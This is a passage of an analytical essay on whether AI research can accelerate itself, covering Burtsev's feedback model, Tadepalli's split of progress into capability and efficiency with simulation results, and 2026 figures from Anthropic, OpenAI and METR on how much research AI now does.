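Burtsev chose these feedback strengths to show different patterns, not as forecasts. The outcome doesn't change abruptly when the reproduction number reaches 1. Feedback far too weak to sustain itself still brings superintelligence 22 years closer, and feedback just strong enough to sustain itself could look like ordinary progress. Stronger feedback shortens the later stage far more than the earlier one. In every case the reproduction number eventually falls below 1, because he assumes a fixed limit to what the current approach to AI can achieve, and research gets harder near that limit.

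Feedback can also sustain itself across companies even if it can't within any one of them. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.8 and each also passes on a gain of 0.3 to the other, the combined number is 1.1, but measurements within either company would show only 0.8.

### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli objects that the usual model treats researchers as interchangeable. In Jones's equation, some number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

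He therefore divides AI research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. Acceleration requires both to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other.

If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck. With his value of 0.61 for how easily one task can substitute for another, an AI that can do half the tasks raises research output at most sixfold, even with unlimited AI labour. If it can do 90 percent of the tasks, the maximum is about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same AI workforce over more tasks.

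Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which doubles every 131 days. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. He counts only 46 percent of the horizon's growth, because the rest came from additional compute. The resulting return on capability is 3.45, above the required 1.

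The return on efficiency is only 1.07. He calculates it by dividing annual growth in efficiency by annual growth in research staff. The number of staff grew about 2.4-fold a year. For efficiency, he pools four estimates that differ widely, and the last column shows the return each would give on its own.

| Evidence on efficiency | Improvement per year | Return on efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
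| Compute to train language models to a fixed standard | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Compute to train image classifiers to a fixed standard | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Language-model gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

The last row comes from a study that retrained older language models with and without particular innovations. It accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on how much compute a developer uses. If that is right, much of the measured progress in software might have been impossible on a fixed stock of chips, which is the situation these models describe. However, developers may have found so many methods that depend on scale because they were scaling up. With fixed compute, they might have looked for others.

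Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of the simulations, and efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 percent. He warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The figure mostly reflects the disagreement about efficiency, since no simulation in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85 percent in the fastest fifth did.

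The model leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage would stop the loop. It also counts higher-quality work as greater efficiency, which brings back some of the interchangeability that Tadepalli set out to remove. He finds this easier to accept within a single task than across research as a whole. An AI with better research judgment than any human would count only as more efficient at a task people could already do, so the model may understate the most dramatic possibilities.

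### What the laboratories report

Anthropic has published the most direct measure of how much research AI does. The company sorted its model development work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

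That is a large change in six months, but slower than Tadepalli's calculation would suggest. The share of work that people lead fell by about a quarter, while at his estimated rate, the share that only people can do should have fallen by almost three-quarters. Anthropic's figure probably doesn't measure the same thing, because a company may take months to hand over work that its AI can already do. If it did measure the same thing, and his other inputs were right, the return on capability would be about 0.8 instead of 3.45. The comparison still makes it less certain that capability will easily pass the threshold.

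Anthropic also found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress that it could attribute to AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The two findings are compatible. If coding took up 57 percent of research time and became eight times faster, research as a whole would only double in speed, and eight times as many lines of code isn't necessarily eight times as much useful work.

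Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that AI is changing parts of research beyond coding. Anthropic tested Claude against human researchers on decisions about AI research, and Claude Mythos Preview came out ahead 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models released in 2025. Choosing what to try could become a bottleneck once AI has taken over the coding.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. People still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks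 as flat. An AI that can do an intern's work might save a company a great deal of time without shortening the doubling time, if the research still has to wait for people to make the difficult decisions.

The laboratories produced these figures themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work its models led. Outside surveys give lower numbers. METR asked technical workers how much AI had increased their productivity, and the answers came to between 1.4-fold and twofold, at most half of what Anthropic's engineers reported. Over the same 16 points, that would be only 2 to 4 percent per point, far below the 15 percent threshold. These are also self-reports, from a wider group of workers, many of whom may have less use for AI than the people who build it.

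Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could randomly assign some teams extra researchers and others extra compute, then compare their progress. This would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both.
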